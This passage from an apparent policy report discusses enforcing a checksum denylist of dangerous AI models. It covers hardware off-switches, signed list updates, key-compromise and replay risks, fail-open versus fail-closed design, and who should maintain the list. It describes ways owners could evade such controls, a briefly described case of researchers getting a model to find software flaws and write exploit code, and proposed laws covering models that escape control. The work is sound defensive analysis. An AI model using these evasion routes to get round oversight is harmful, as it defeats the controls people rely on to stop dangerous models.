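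Petrie also designed the off-switch for a different problem, preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which suits a ban on large training runs. Ansari similarly argues that a state laboratory could edit a chip's circuits directly but could not afford to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore proposes that protection should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave evidence when a state tampers with its chips. But a single server can be enough to run a very large model, so even an attack that is too expensive to repeat could defeat a model list.

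### Chips already sold, foreign chips and cost

New hardware would also take years to become widespread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If development began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari considers hardware off-switches plausible but says they have no working prototypes.

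Supporters can reply that old chips soon become a small part of total computing power. Petrie cites research that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the check, chips sold before the change would provide less than 4 per cent of the total after four years. This is a good answer for training, because a developer who wants to compete needs a large share of the world's newest chips. It is weaker for running models, because there could be just as many old chips as before, and they could still run the models they run today.

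People could also avoid the check by using foreign chips. Ansari finds that assessments of China's progress vary widely, from "generations behind" in some manufacturing equipment to chips that approach recent Western designs. A mandatory check could speed up that progress. Ansari describes a model of export controls in which overly strict rules encourage a rival to develop its own industry, and a GPU that might block a customer's model would give buyers a similar reason to buy other chips. An agreement that includes China could close much of this gap, but both governments would have to trust the mechanism, which is the problem Cankaya's system is meant to solve.

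The cost could be low. Cankaya's target for a system added to existing data centres is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has built such a system. Other problems, such as delayed approvals and models blocked by mistake, depend more on the list than on the chip.

### Nvidia's position and the Chip Security Act

Any check in GPU drivers, firmware or circuits would need Nvidia's cooperation or a law that compelled it. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not, because a built-in one would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit.

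This is a serious objection, since anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. In response, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys and giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft would not affect every chip. These measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Nvidia's security argument also serves its commercial interest, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

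*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that manufacturers could benefit from some controls. If governments could verify where chips are and how people use them, they might allow sales to more countries. Manufacturers could also stop customers from using cheap gaming GPUs in data centres against the terms of sale. These benefits come from knowing a chip's location or general use. A check for particular models offers Nvidia much less, because few customers would pay more for a GPU that can block their software.

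Nvidia has changed its position on location tracking. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that semiconductor companies seemed to dislike a proposed American law on the subject, and quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denying that there was any evidence of AI chip smuggling. In late 2026, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

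The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The Commerce Department would also have to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

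Transformer reports that the bill does not specify how to track a chip, but one popular method uses the same kind of built-in key as attestation. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 from the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

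The Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it earlier in the year, and the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Congressional leaders then agreed to include it in the final defence package, and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

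If the Act becomes law, chips that can prove their identity to an outside server may become normal. A system that attests models would also need chips that can do this, but none of the Act's main provisions would require a chip to identify the model it is running or refuse to run a model.

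## Signing, distributing and updating the list

An enforcement point needs a genuine and recent copy of the list. Software updates pose the same problem, because anyone who can install a false update on a computer can take control of it. The Update Framework is an open specification for secure updates, begun in 2009, and most of it would suit a checksum list with little change. It is designed to resist an outsider who intercepts the connection or takes over a download server. A checksum list must also withstand the machine's owner, who may want to run a listed model, and some of the framework's defences are weaker against owners.

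### What is in the file

A denylist based on the framework might contain the following fields (the values are invented).

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 412 | A machine that has version 412 rejects version 411 |
| Issue date | 1 March, 09:00 UTC | Records when the maintainer produced the list |
| Expiry date | 8 March, 09:00 UTC | After this, the machine needs a newer list |
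| Entries | Checksum, hashing method, date and reason for listing | Identify the models |
| Signatures | Five, each with the identifier of its key | Prove that enough key holders approved the list |

The signatures cover all the other fields, including the expiry date. The framework's own files have no issue date, but one would help anyone who later checks how quickly the maintainer acted.

Keeping up with Qwen's derivatives would require adding about 1,400 checksums a week. At 32 bytes each, they would add about 45 kilobytes a week to the list. An ordinary disk can hold that easily, but the protected memory in a chip or firmware may have much less room.

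### How Secure Boot ran short of space

Secure Boot has a denylist, called dbx, of startup programs that a computer must refuse even though they have valid signatures. In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the program that starts most Linux systems. Eclypsium's *There's a Hole in the Boot* explains that the flaw let attackers run their own code during startup even with Secure Boot on. Computers needed a dbx update to block the flawed versions, but a notice on Openwall (2020) warned that the update would also stop old installation discs from working.

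The update added 3 certificates and 150 checksums to dbx. According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, this took 10 of the 32 kilobytes that computers typically reserve for the list, so three such incidents would nearly have filled it. Ubuntu's *GRUB2 Secure Boot Bypass 2021* says that using up the space would have left computers unable to start. Microsoft later faced the same limit when it needed to block Windows boot managers from a period of more than ten years.

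Linux developers and Microsoft responded with a scheme called SBAT. As Eclypsium describes it, each startup component has a generation number, and computers refuse any component whose number is too low. One number can therefore replace dozens of checksums. This works because the number is inside a signed file, where an attacker can't change it. An allowlist of signed AI models could use the same method to withdraw all of a developer's older versions at once. The method would not help a denylist, because people who retrain a forbidden model can leave the number out or invent one.

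A checksum list should be kept out of scarce protected memory. Thirty-two kilobytes would hold about 1,000 checksums, and Qwen's derivatives alone would fill that space in five days. A chip could instead store only the latest list's version number and checksum, and use them to verify a full copy on an ordinary disk.

### From the maintainer to the machine

The Update Framework divides signing between four roles, each with its own keys. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, uses the same four roles. An update to a checksum list would work as follows.

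1. The maintainer adds an entry, raises the version number and sets a new expiry date. The holders of the "targets" keys sign the new list. They keep these keys offline, where an intruder on the maintainer's network can't reach them.
2. The "snapshot" role signs a file stating which versions of the list's parts belong together. If the maintainer kept separate lists for language models and image models, this would stop an attacker from pairing a new copy of one with an old copy of the other.
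3. An automated server signs a very small "timestamp" file that identifies the current snapshot. It does this often, perhaps every hour, so its key has to be online. A thief who stole only this key could not add or remove entries.
4. The enforcement point regularly downloads the timestamp file and stops there if nothing has changed. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot and the list, and checks their signatures, version numbers and expiry dates. It replaces its old list only if every check succeeds.

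The "root" role specifies which keys are valid for every role. Each machine comes with a root file built in. To replace a stolen key, the root key holders sign a new root file, which needs enough signatures from both the old and new root keys. A machine that has been switched off for years can download each intermediate root file in turn to reach the current keys.

Since the signatures protect the files on any server, the maintainer can let universities or cloud companies host copies.

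### Stolen keys, old lists and missing updates

A thief with enough keys could sign a list that blocked harmless models or allowed dangerous ones. The framework makes this harder by requiring several signatures, and root key holders can replace stolen keys once they discover the theft. If a thief gets enough root keys, however, the framework has no safe way to recover remotely. The maintainer would have to deliver new root keys by some other route, which could mean replacing the hardware if the old keys were built into a chip's circuits.

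An attacker without any signing keys could replay an old list. Suppose version 400 of a denylist added a dangerous model. Version 399 still has valid signatures, so a machine that checked only signatures would accept it and run the model. To prevent this, the machine can store the highest version number it has accepted and reject any list with a lower one. An owner could erase the stored number by reinstalling the software, so if the owner might try to evade the list, the machine needs to keep the number in a hardware counter that can only go up.

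The Update Framework's *Security* describes a "fast-forward" attack, in which someone publishes files with enormous version numbers so that later, genuine ones look out of date. Under the framework, machines recover by deleting the stored numbers when the root role replaces the affected keys. A hardware counter can't go back down, so the designers could instead put a key generation number before the version number. Version 1 under the third set of keys would then outrank version 1,000,000,000 under the second.

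The attacker could also keep new lists from reaching the machine. Expiry dates limit how long this can go unnoticed, which is why the timestamp file needs frequent signing. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this by far the framework's most controversial part, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That may be right for ordinary updates, but the threat to a kill switch is broad because any machine's owner can block its updates.

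An owner can also defeat an expiry date by setting the machine's clock back. A connected machine could guard against this by sending a random number to a time server and requiring a signed reply that contains both the number and the current time. If the owner blocked the reply, the machine would have no reliable time and could treat its list as expired.

### Different lists for different users

Version numbers and expiry dates do not stop a maintainer, or a thief with enough keys, from signing two different lists with the same version number. Most machines might receive one list, while a particular company receives another that blocks its main model. Both lists would have valid signatures, and no machine could detect the problem from its own copy alone.

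A public append-only log makes this visible. The maintainer submits the checksum of every list to the log, and machines accept a list only with proof that its checksum is in the log. If the log is a Merkle tree, the structure used for hashing large models, the proof for one list among a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Anyone watching the log could see if two different lists had the same version number. The log doesn't need to contain the lists' entries, so this would also work for a list, such as Thorn's, that the maintainer shares only with selected companies.

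The log's operator could show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare what they receive. Machines could also require several observers' signatures on the log's current state. Even then, a log reveals a second list only after somebody publishes it, and it can't show whether an entry in an otherwise normal list is justified.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose that nine people or organisations each hold one key, and that each key independently has a 5 per cent chance of compromise over some period. If five signatures are required, the chance that an attacker gets enough keys is

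P = Σ C(9, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(9−i), summed over i from 5 to 9,

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from nine. The result is about 0.003 per cent, or 1 in 30,000.

A high threshold also makes it harder for the maintainer to act quickly. If there is an 80 per cent chance of reaching each holder within an hour, the same formula with 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance of reaching enough of them.

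| Signatures required from nine holders | Attacker gets enough keys | Enough holders reachable within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.00000003% | 44% |

Requiring five of nine holders to sign is better on both counts than relying on a single holder, who would have a 5 per cent chance of losing the key and an 80 per cent chance of answering. Requiring eight adds little protection and would delay more than half of emergency listings beyond the first hour. It would also let an attacker block a listing by keeping two holders away from their keys, instead of five.

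These figures depend heavily on the assumption that keys are exposed independently of one another. If all nine holders used the same model of security device, and there were a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed every key, the risk would be about 1 per cent whatever the threshold. That is 300 times the figure calculated for five signatures. The choice of holders, a question of governance, therefore matters at least as much as their number.

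The roles can also have different thresholds. Replacing root keys can usually wait a few days. If each root key holder had a 99 per cent chance of being reachable within a week, a threshold of eight would be met 99.7 per cent of the time.

### A blocklist that stopped reaching machines

Updates can fail to arrive even when no attacker interferes. Microsoft maintains a blocklist of Windows drivers with known security flaws, because attackers sometimes install a genuine but flawed driver to take control of a computer. Microsoft (2021) said in December of that year that Windows Update automatically delivered this blocklist to several classes of protected device.

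In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows was not keeping its vulnerable driver blocklist up to date. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* reports that a fully patched version of Windows 10 still had rules dated 12 December 2019. Microsoft's *KB5020779—The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* acknowledges that the company had updated the list only with full releases of Windows, and says that the October 2022 update fixed this.

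A 90-day expiry period would have exposed the problem by March 2020 if the machines had reported it. The maintainer of a model list should therefore track which version machines hold, as well as which version it has published. Machines could report only the version number, without revealing which models they run.

The copy on users' machines still lags behind. Microsoft says it usually updates the built-in blocklist once or twice a year and offers the latest copy as an optional update. It also holds back some entries because blocking a driver can make a device malfunction or, in rare cases, crash the computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-50238* (2025), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, treats the remaining gap between the online and built-in lists as a vulnerability. Microsoft says general users get a smaller list to avoid compatibility problems. A model list would face similar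 pressure to hold back an entry that would stop a widely used product from working.

### When no current list arrives

If a machine's list has expired and it can't get another, The Update Framework requires the machine to stop the update and report the problem. The framework leaves the next step to the program using it, so the designers of a checksum list would have to choose between failing open (running models anyway) and failing closed (refusing to run them).

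If machines fail open, an owner who wants to use a newly denylisted model only has to block the update. The old entries are still useful, so a sensible fail-open machine would keep enforcing an expired denylist. The owner would then gain access only to models added since the machine's last update.

Failing closed gives the owner a strong reason to allow updates, but it makes every machine depend on the maintainer. If the key holders could not sign a replacement in time, all fail-closed machines with the same list would stop loading models at the same moment. An attacker who kept the maintainer's servers offline for long enough might cause this without stealing a key.

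The usual compromise is a grace period. After the list expires, the machine keeps using it for a fixed time and warns the owner, then refuses to load models. Suppose the maintainer issues a list every day, each list lasts seven days, and the grace period is another seven. A machine whose last update came just before a model was listed could run that model for up to 14 days. In return, the maintainer would have at least 13 days to repair an outage. Shortening either period would stop the model sooner but leave less time for repairs.

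Web browsers mostly failed open when checking whether a website's certificate had been revoked. The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, for example after someone steals the site's private key. Under an older method called OCSP, the browser queried the authority about each certificate as it connected. If no reply came, browsers generally connected anyway, because otherwise a fault at the authority would have cut people off from working websites. But an attacker who had the stolen key and controlled the connection could impersonate the site and block the query, so the browser would accept the revoked certificate.

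Mozilla's *CRLite* describes the replacement in Firefox. The browser downloads a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs, updates it every 12 hours and checks certificates against it locally. Mozilla switched this on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop using OCSP for the most basic type of certificate in Firefox 142. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*, suggests that Mozilla may have finished the work because Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, was about to end its own OCSP service.

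Each machine should likewise store a copy of the model list. It could then load models without querying a server, and the maintainer would not learn which models everybody was running. An attacker could still block updates, but would have to keep blocking them until the local copy was out of date. The choice between failing open and failing closed would still arise, but much less often.

CRLite also shows that distributing a large list can take little bandwidth. It covers about four million revocations with an average download of 300 kilobytes a day, while Chrome's equivalent uses 600 kilobytes to cover a hand-picked 1 per cent of them. Mozilla argues that picking out the important revocations is unsafe because about half give no reason, and the reasons given are often ambiguous. This is a good argument for requiring a clear reason in every entry of a model list, so that machines can give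 urgent entries priority.

CRLite's compression may not suit a list of AI model checksums. It uses filters that test whether an item is in a set without storing each item in full, but these filters sometimes match items outside the set. Mozilla can correct these errors because the public logs list the certificates that exist. Nobody has a complete record of private AI models, so a similar filter could occasionally block a harmless one. Full checksums are small enough for most computers to store, which avoids that risk.

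### Machines without a network connection

Some laboratories, hospitals and military sites keep computers off the internet to protect their data. Staff can bring the list in on a memory stick, along with the snapshot and timestamp files, and the computer makes the same checks as it would online. At a large site, staff could load the files onto one internal server, which would pass them to the other computers.

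Periodic delivery delays new listings. If staff bring in a new list every Monday, a listing published at a random time waits three and a half days on average and up to seven. With monthly deliveries, the average wait is about 15 days. This delay may be acceptable at a site with guards and a fixed set of models, but a dangerous model already there could do considerable damage in the meantime.

Expiry dates also have to allow for the time a new list takes to reach a site. A site with monthly deliveries might need a list that lasts 45 days, while connected machines could use one that lasts seven. If the maintainer published both versions, the owner of a connected machine could install the longer one and block updates for six weeks. The maintainer could prevent this by issuing the longer version only to registered sites and including in it the identifiers of the machines allowed to use it.

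Isolated machines can't get the date from a time server, so they need a clock that the owner can't easily reset. The hardware could instead limit the number of model loads between updates, which would avoid the need for a clock but would not limit how long a model could run after loading.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

These defences help to deliver the list that the maintainer signed, even if it contains a mistake. CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused one of the largest computer failures on record by sending a faulty update to its customers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of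 the total.

The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike classified as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule used a 21st input, while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value for that input, so they had not exposed the error. The company's checking software also missed it because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply all 21.

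CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after little more than an hour. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update's release.

Before a rule update crashed 8.5 million machines in July, CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not take the same precautions with rule updates. Afterwards it began sending each rule update to a small group first and widening the release only if no problems appeared. If engineers had sent the July update to 1 per cent of the affected machines first and stopped it there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

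A maintainer should release model lists in stages too. A checksum list has a much simpler format than CrowdStrike's rules, but a program can still mishandle an unusually long file or an unexpected field. Enforcement points should reject a list they can't read and keep the previous one, so that a bad file doesn't stop the machine from accepting a corrected list.

The rollout stages have to be short if the list is to work as a kill switch. After BootHole, Ubuntu planned to release its dbx update to 4 per cent of machines a day over 25 days, according to its development tracker, Launchpad (2020). That was reasonable for an update that could stop a laptop from starting, but a dangerous model could spread widely in that time. An urgent listing might instead go to 1 per cent of machines for 15 minutes, then 10 per cent for 45 minutes, then everyone. An hour would reveal crashes, though it might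 miss a problem that appears only when a machine restarts.

For planned withdrawals, the maintainer can take more time and approve a replacement first. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, similarly advises Secure Boot administrators to update the programs they trust before blocking the old ones.

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install rule updates. Companies that run a checksum list for their own protection would want the same control, since they know which of their machines are critical. But under a compulsory list, an owner could delay an update to keep a dangerous model running. The maintainer could let owners choose when to install an update, as long as they install it before the current list expires.

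## Who keeps the list and how a model gets on or off it

Five of nine key holders may be able to sign an urgent list within an hour, but someone first has to decide that a model belongs on it. No country has a settled procedure for deciding this for a general-purpose model. The US government made a similar decision without a list in June 2026, when it cut off access to two of Anthropic's newest models.

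### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

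The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify security flaws in software and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said no other department had reviewed the order, because this kind of letter does not require such a review.

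On 26 June Commerce allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

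Nobody needed a checksum list, because both models ran on servers that Anthropic could control. The government gave the company no written evidence, no chance to reply beforehand and no end date, and the only independent appeal was a lawsuit. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Legion LegalTech dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle whether the order was lawful.

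### What governments can order

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this power probably doesn't cover an AI model's answers. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself, and Fable's users never see its weights. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but it restricted foreigners from all countries.

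People who download an open-weight model receive the technology, so that objection would not apply. However, the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, as published models usually are. Commerce would therefore have the most power before a developer published the weights and the least after copies had spread, when a checksum list would be most useful.

The European Union has a clearer power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider first and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge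 the decision in the EU's courts.

But a provider cannot get downloaded weights back, and Article 93 does not cover hosting sites, chipmakers or most people who retrain models. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could still publish the checksums of a recalled model, which would help hosting sites that wanted to cooperate.

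The US Congress is considering several new powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE's emergency power would apply to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give power to the Department of Homeland Security (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises.

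| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | It seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders available almost immediately after the law passes |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Developer has no approval to release it |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce regulator | It is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting other officials | It escapes control, or its unintended conduct causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
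| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape |

None of these was law in early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November. It would cover only companies that offer a model as a service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a developer that only published weights would be exempt. To stop copies, a government would need authority over hosting sites, cloud providers or chipmakers as well as developers.

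### Whether a US ban could reach hosts and clouds

MacCarthy thinks a ban on open-weight models that fail a safety review could work through hosting sites and cloud companies. He compares the objection that bad actors would ignore the ban to the argument that if governments outlawed guns, only outlaws would have them. Governments ban guns and child pornography anyway, and he thinks the public is safer for it.

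A law can be worthwhile even if some people break it. But cloud companies often can't tell which model a customer is running, and a small group with one copy and its own hardware wouldn't need a cloud or a hosting site. A ban would work much better against companies that build products on a listed model, since they have lawyers, auditors and customers who would notice a violation.

Critics also say that American companies would lose models that their foreign competitors kept. In response, MacCarthy proposes making safety compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give China a reason to cooperate. That might persuade a developer that charges American customers, but one that gives its weights away has less to lose from a sales ban.

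A more immediate problem is that the government may have no failed reviews on which to base the ban. MacCarthy says the Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, which he considers a mistake. Congress would have to bring these models under review, define failure and specify who must obey the ban.

### Possible maintainers

A government could keep the list itself or leave it to somebody else. The table gives a rough judgement of five candidates.

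| Maintainer | Expertise | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Legal authority | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of AI developers | High | Fast if members agree | Severe, since members would judge rivals | Contracts only | Low outside members' countries |
| Chip or cloud company | High on enforcement, lower on danger | Fastest | Sells to the developers it would judge | Its own products and contracts | Low among rival states |
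| National regulator or AI security institute | High at the best institutes | Days, with emergency powers | Political and intelligence interests | Strong at home, if a law grants it | Mostly allies |
| Independent non-profit | Has to hire or borrow it | Hours to days | Depends on its funders | None of its own | Moderate |
| International body | Borrowed from members | Slow | National interests | What its treaty grants | Highest among members |

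AI developers know the most about testing models, but they would struggle to look impartial. The report about Fable came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic, invests in it and rents it servers. S&P Global mentions a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. Amazon's researchers may have acted properly, but if developers controlled the list, people would question whether each listing of a competitor's model was impartial.

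A chip company could act fastest, but rival governments would doubt its independence from its own government. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors. China would probably not let Nvidia decide which models Chinese hospitals may run.

AI security institutes have the right skills to keep the list but usually have little power. Britain's institute tests models with their developers' cooperation and cannot ban a model. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues the export orders. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. Developers may be less willing to show their models to an institute that supplies evidence for such threats.

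The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is an example of a non-profit maintainer. According to its *Our Dynamic Lists*, more than 200 technology companies used its services in 2025, and its list of abusive images has more than 3.2 million hashes. Its analysts assess each image before listing it. The companies pay for these services, but independent trustees outnumber industry trustees on the board. Like Thorn, however, the IWF can rely on a criminal law, while a general model list would have no such law behind it.

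An international body would be the most widely accepted, but it might take years to set up and could let any major power protect its own companies. For a small denylist, a non-profit with directors from several countries seems the best starting point. National institutes could test the models, and each government could decide whether to make the list compulsory in its territory. This would sacrifice some speed and legal force, but no single government or company would control the list.

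### What "collective" could mean

People who call for a collective list may want one list that everyone decides on together, or several lists that operators choose from. A single list is simpler to enforce, but any mistake or abuse affects everyone who uses it. With several lists, an operator can also require that they agree.

Suppose there are five lists, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of including a given dangerous model and a 1 per cent chance of including a given harmless one.

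| Operator blocks a model on | Chance of blocking a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen list | 50% | 1% |
| Any of the five | 97% | 4.9% |
| At least two of the five | 81% | 0.1% |
| At least three of the five | 50% | 0.001% |

Requiring two lists to agree does better on both counts than relying on one. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because maintainers would read many of the same test reports and so make some of the same errors. An operator who wants to run a dangerous model could choose the most lenient list, so a government that made listing compulsory would have to specify which lists count.

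Browser makers already keep separate lists of the certificate authorities their browsers trust, although they agree common rules with the authorities in an industry forum. Mozilla handles complaints in public, and an authority that breaks the rules has to publish a report on what went wrong. In June 2024, after a series of such failures by an authority called Entrust, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting its new certificates that November. A month later, Mozilla separately decided to do the same, with a slightly different start date. Website owners could keep using their existing certificates until they expired, which gave them time to change supplier.

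Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members add hashes of terrorist images and videos to a shared database, with labels for the type of content. When a member finds a match, it applies its own rules on whether to remove the material. A model list could work the same way, with labels for the kind of danger and the strength of the evidence. GIFCT's weakness is that outsiders cannot inspect the database. Its advisory committee includes governments and civil society, but member companies run the board.

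### Legal limits on a joint refusal

Separate decisions also reduce the legal risk. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is suspect under competition law, even when they cite safety. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association, whose members included its competitors, had refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies would not supply gas to people who used it. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead. An allowlist that AI developers wrote and cloud companies enforced would be similar enough to raise the same concern.

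A fair procedure helps to defend a list under competition law, but only if nobody manipulates it. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit (pipe for electrical wiring) packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit, and the US Supreme Court refused them immunity from competition law. US courts usually weigh the benefits of a safety standard against its effect on competition, so a list with published criteria and an independent panel would have a reasonable defence. EU law permits some restrictive agreements if they bring enough benefit to consumers and go no further than necessary. A law that required companies to block listed models would protect them better than either defence.

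American free-speech law generally leaves private companies free to refuse a model, but it restricts government pressure on them to do so. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers had visited to check what the distributors had done about them. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, even though the commission had no power to ban books. The Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech. MacCarthy calls the administration's safety review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse may face export controls. A "voluntary" denylist backed by the same threat would invite a similar challenge.

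It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. People don't read weights that way, but they do use models to produce text and images, and a court might protect weights for that reason.

### From nomination to vote

No maintainer has adopted a full listing procedure for general-purpose models. The procedure below combines rules from the bodies above, and its time limits are suggestions.

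1. Anyone can report a model, but only registered nominators, such as security institutes, universities, developers and hosting sites, can open a case. They have to declare any commercial interest. They also have to supply the model's checksums and show that this model, not a similar one, produced the evidence.
2. Staff reject weak cases within a week. The maintainer then assigns two testing teams with no connection to the nominator or the developer, and gives them 30 days.
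3. The developer sees the evidence, apart from details that would help an attacker, and has 14 days to reply. If an anonymous person uploaded the model, the maintainer notifies them through the hosting site.
4. A panel of nine votes within another week. Members with a conflict of interest step aside, and listing requires two-thirds of the rest. The key holders check that the panel followed the rules before they sign.
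5. The maintainer publishes the vote, the reasons and any dissent. It keeps hazardous details in a sealed file that the appeal body can read.

This takes about eight weeks. A panel that had to act faster would use the emergency procedure described below.

Requiring a two-thirds vote makes it harder to list a model than to leave it off. This seems right for a denylist, because listing a model takes it away from people who may be using it lawfully. An allowlist would also need a deadline for the panel's decision and a right of appeal if the panel missed it.

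### How strong the evidence can be

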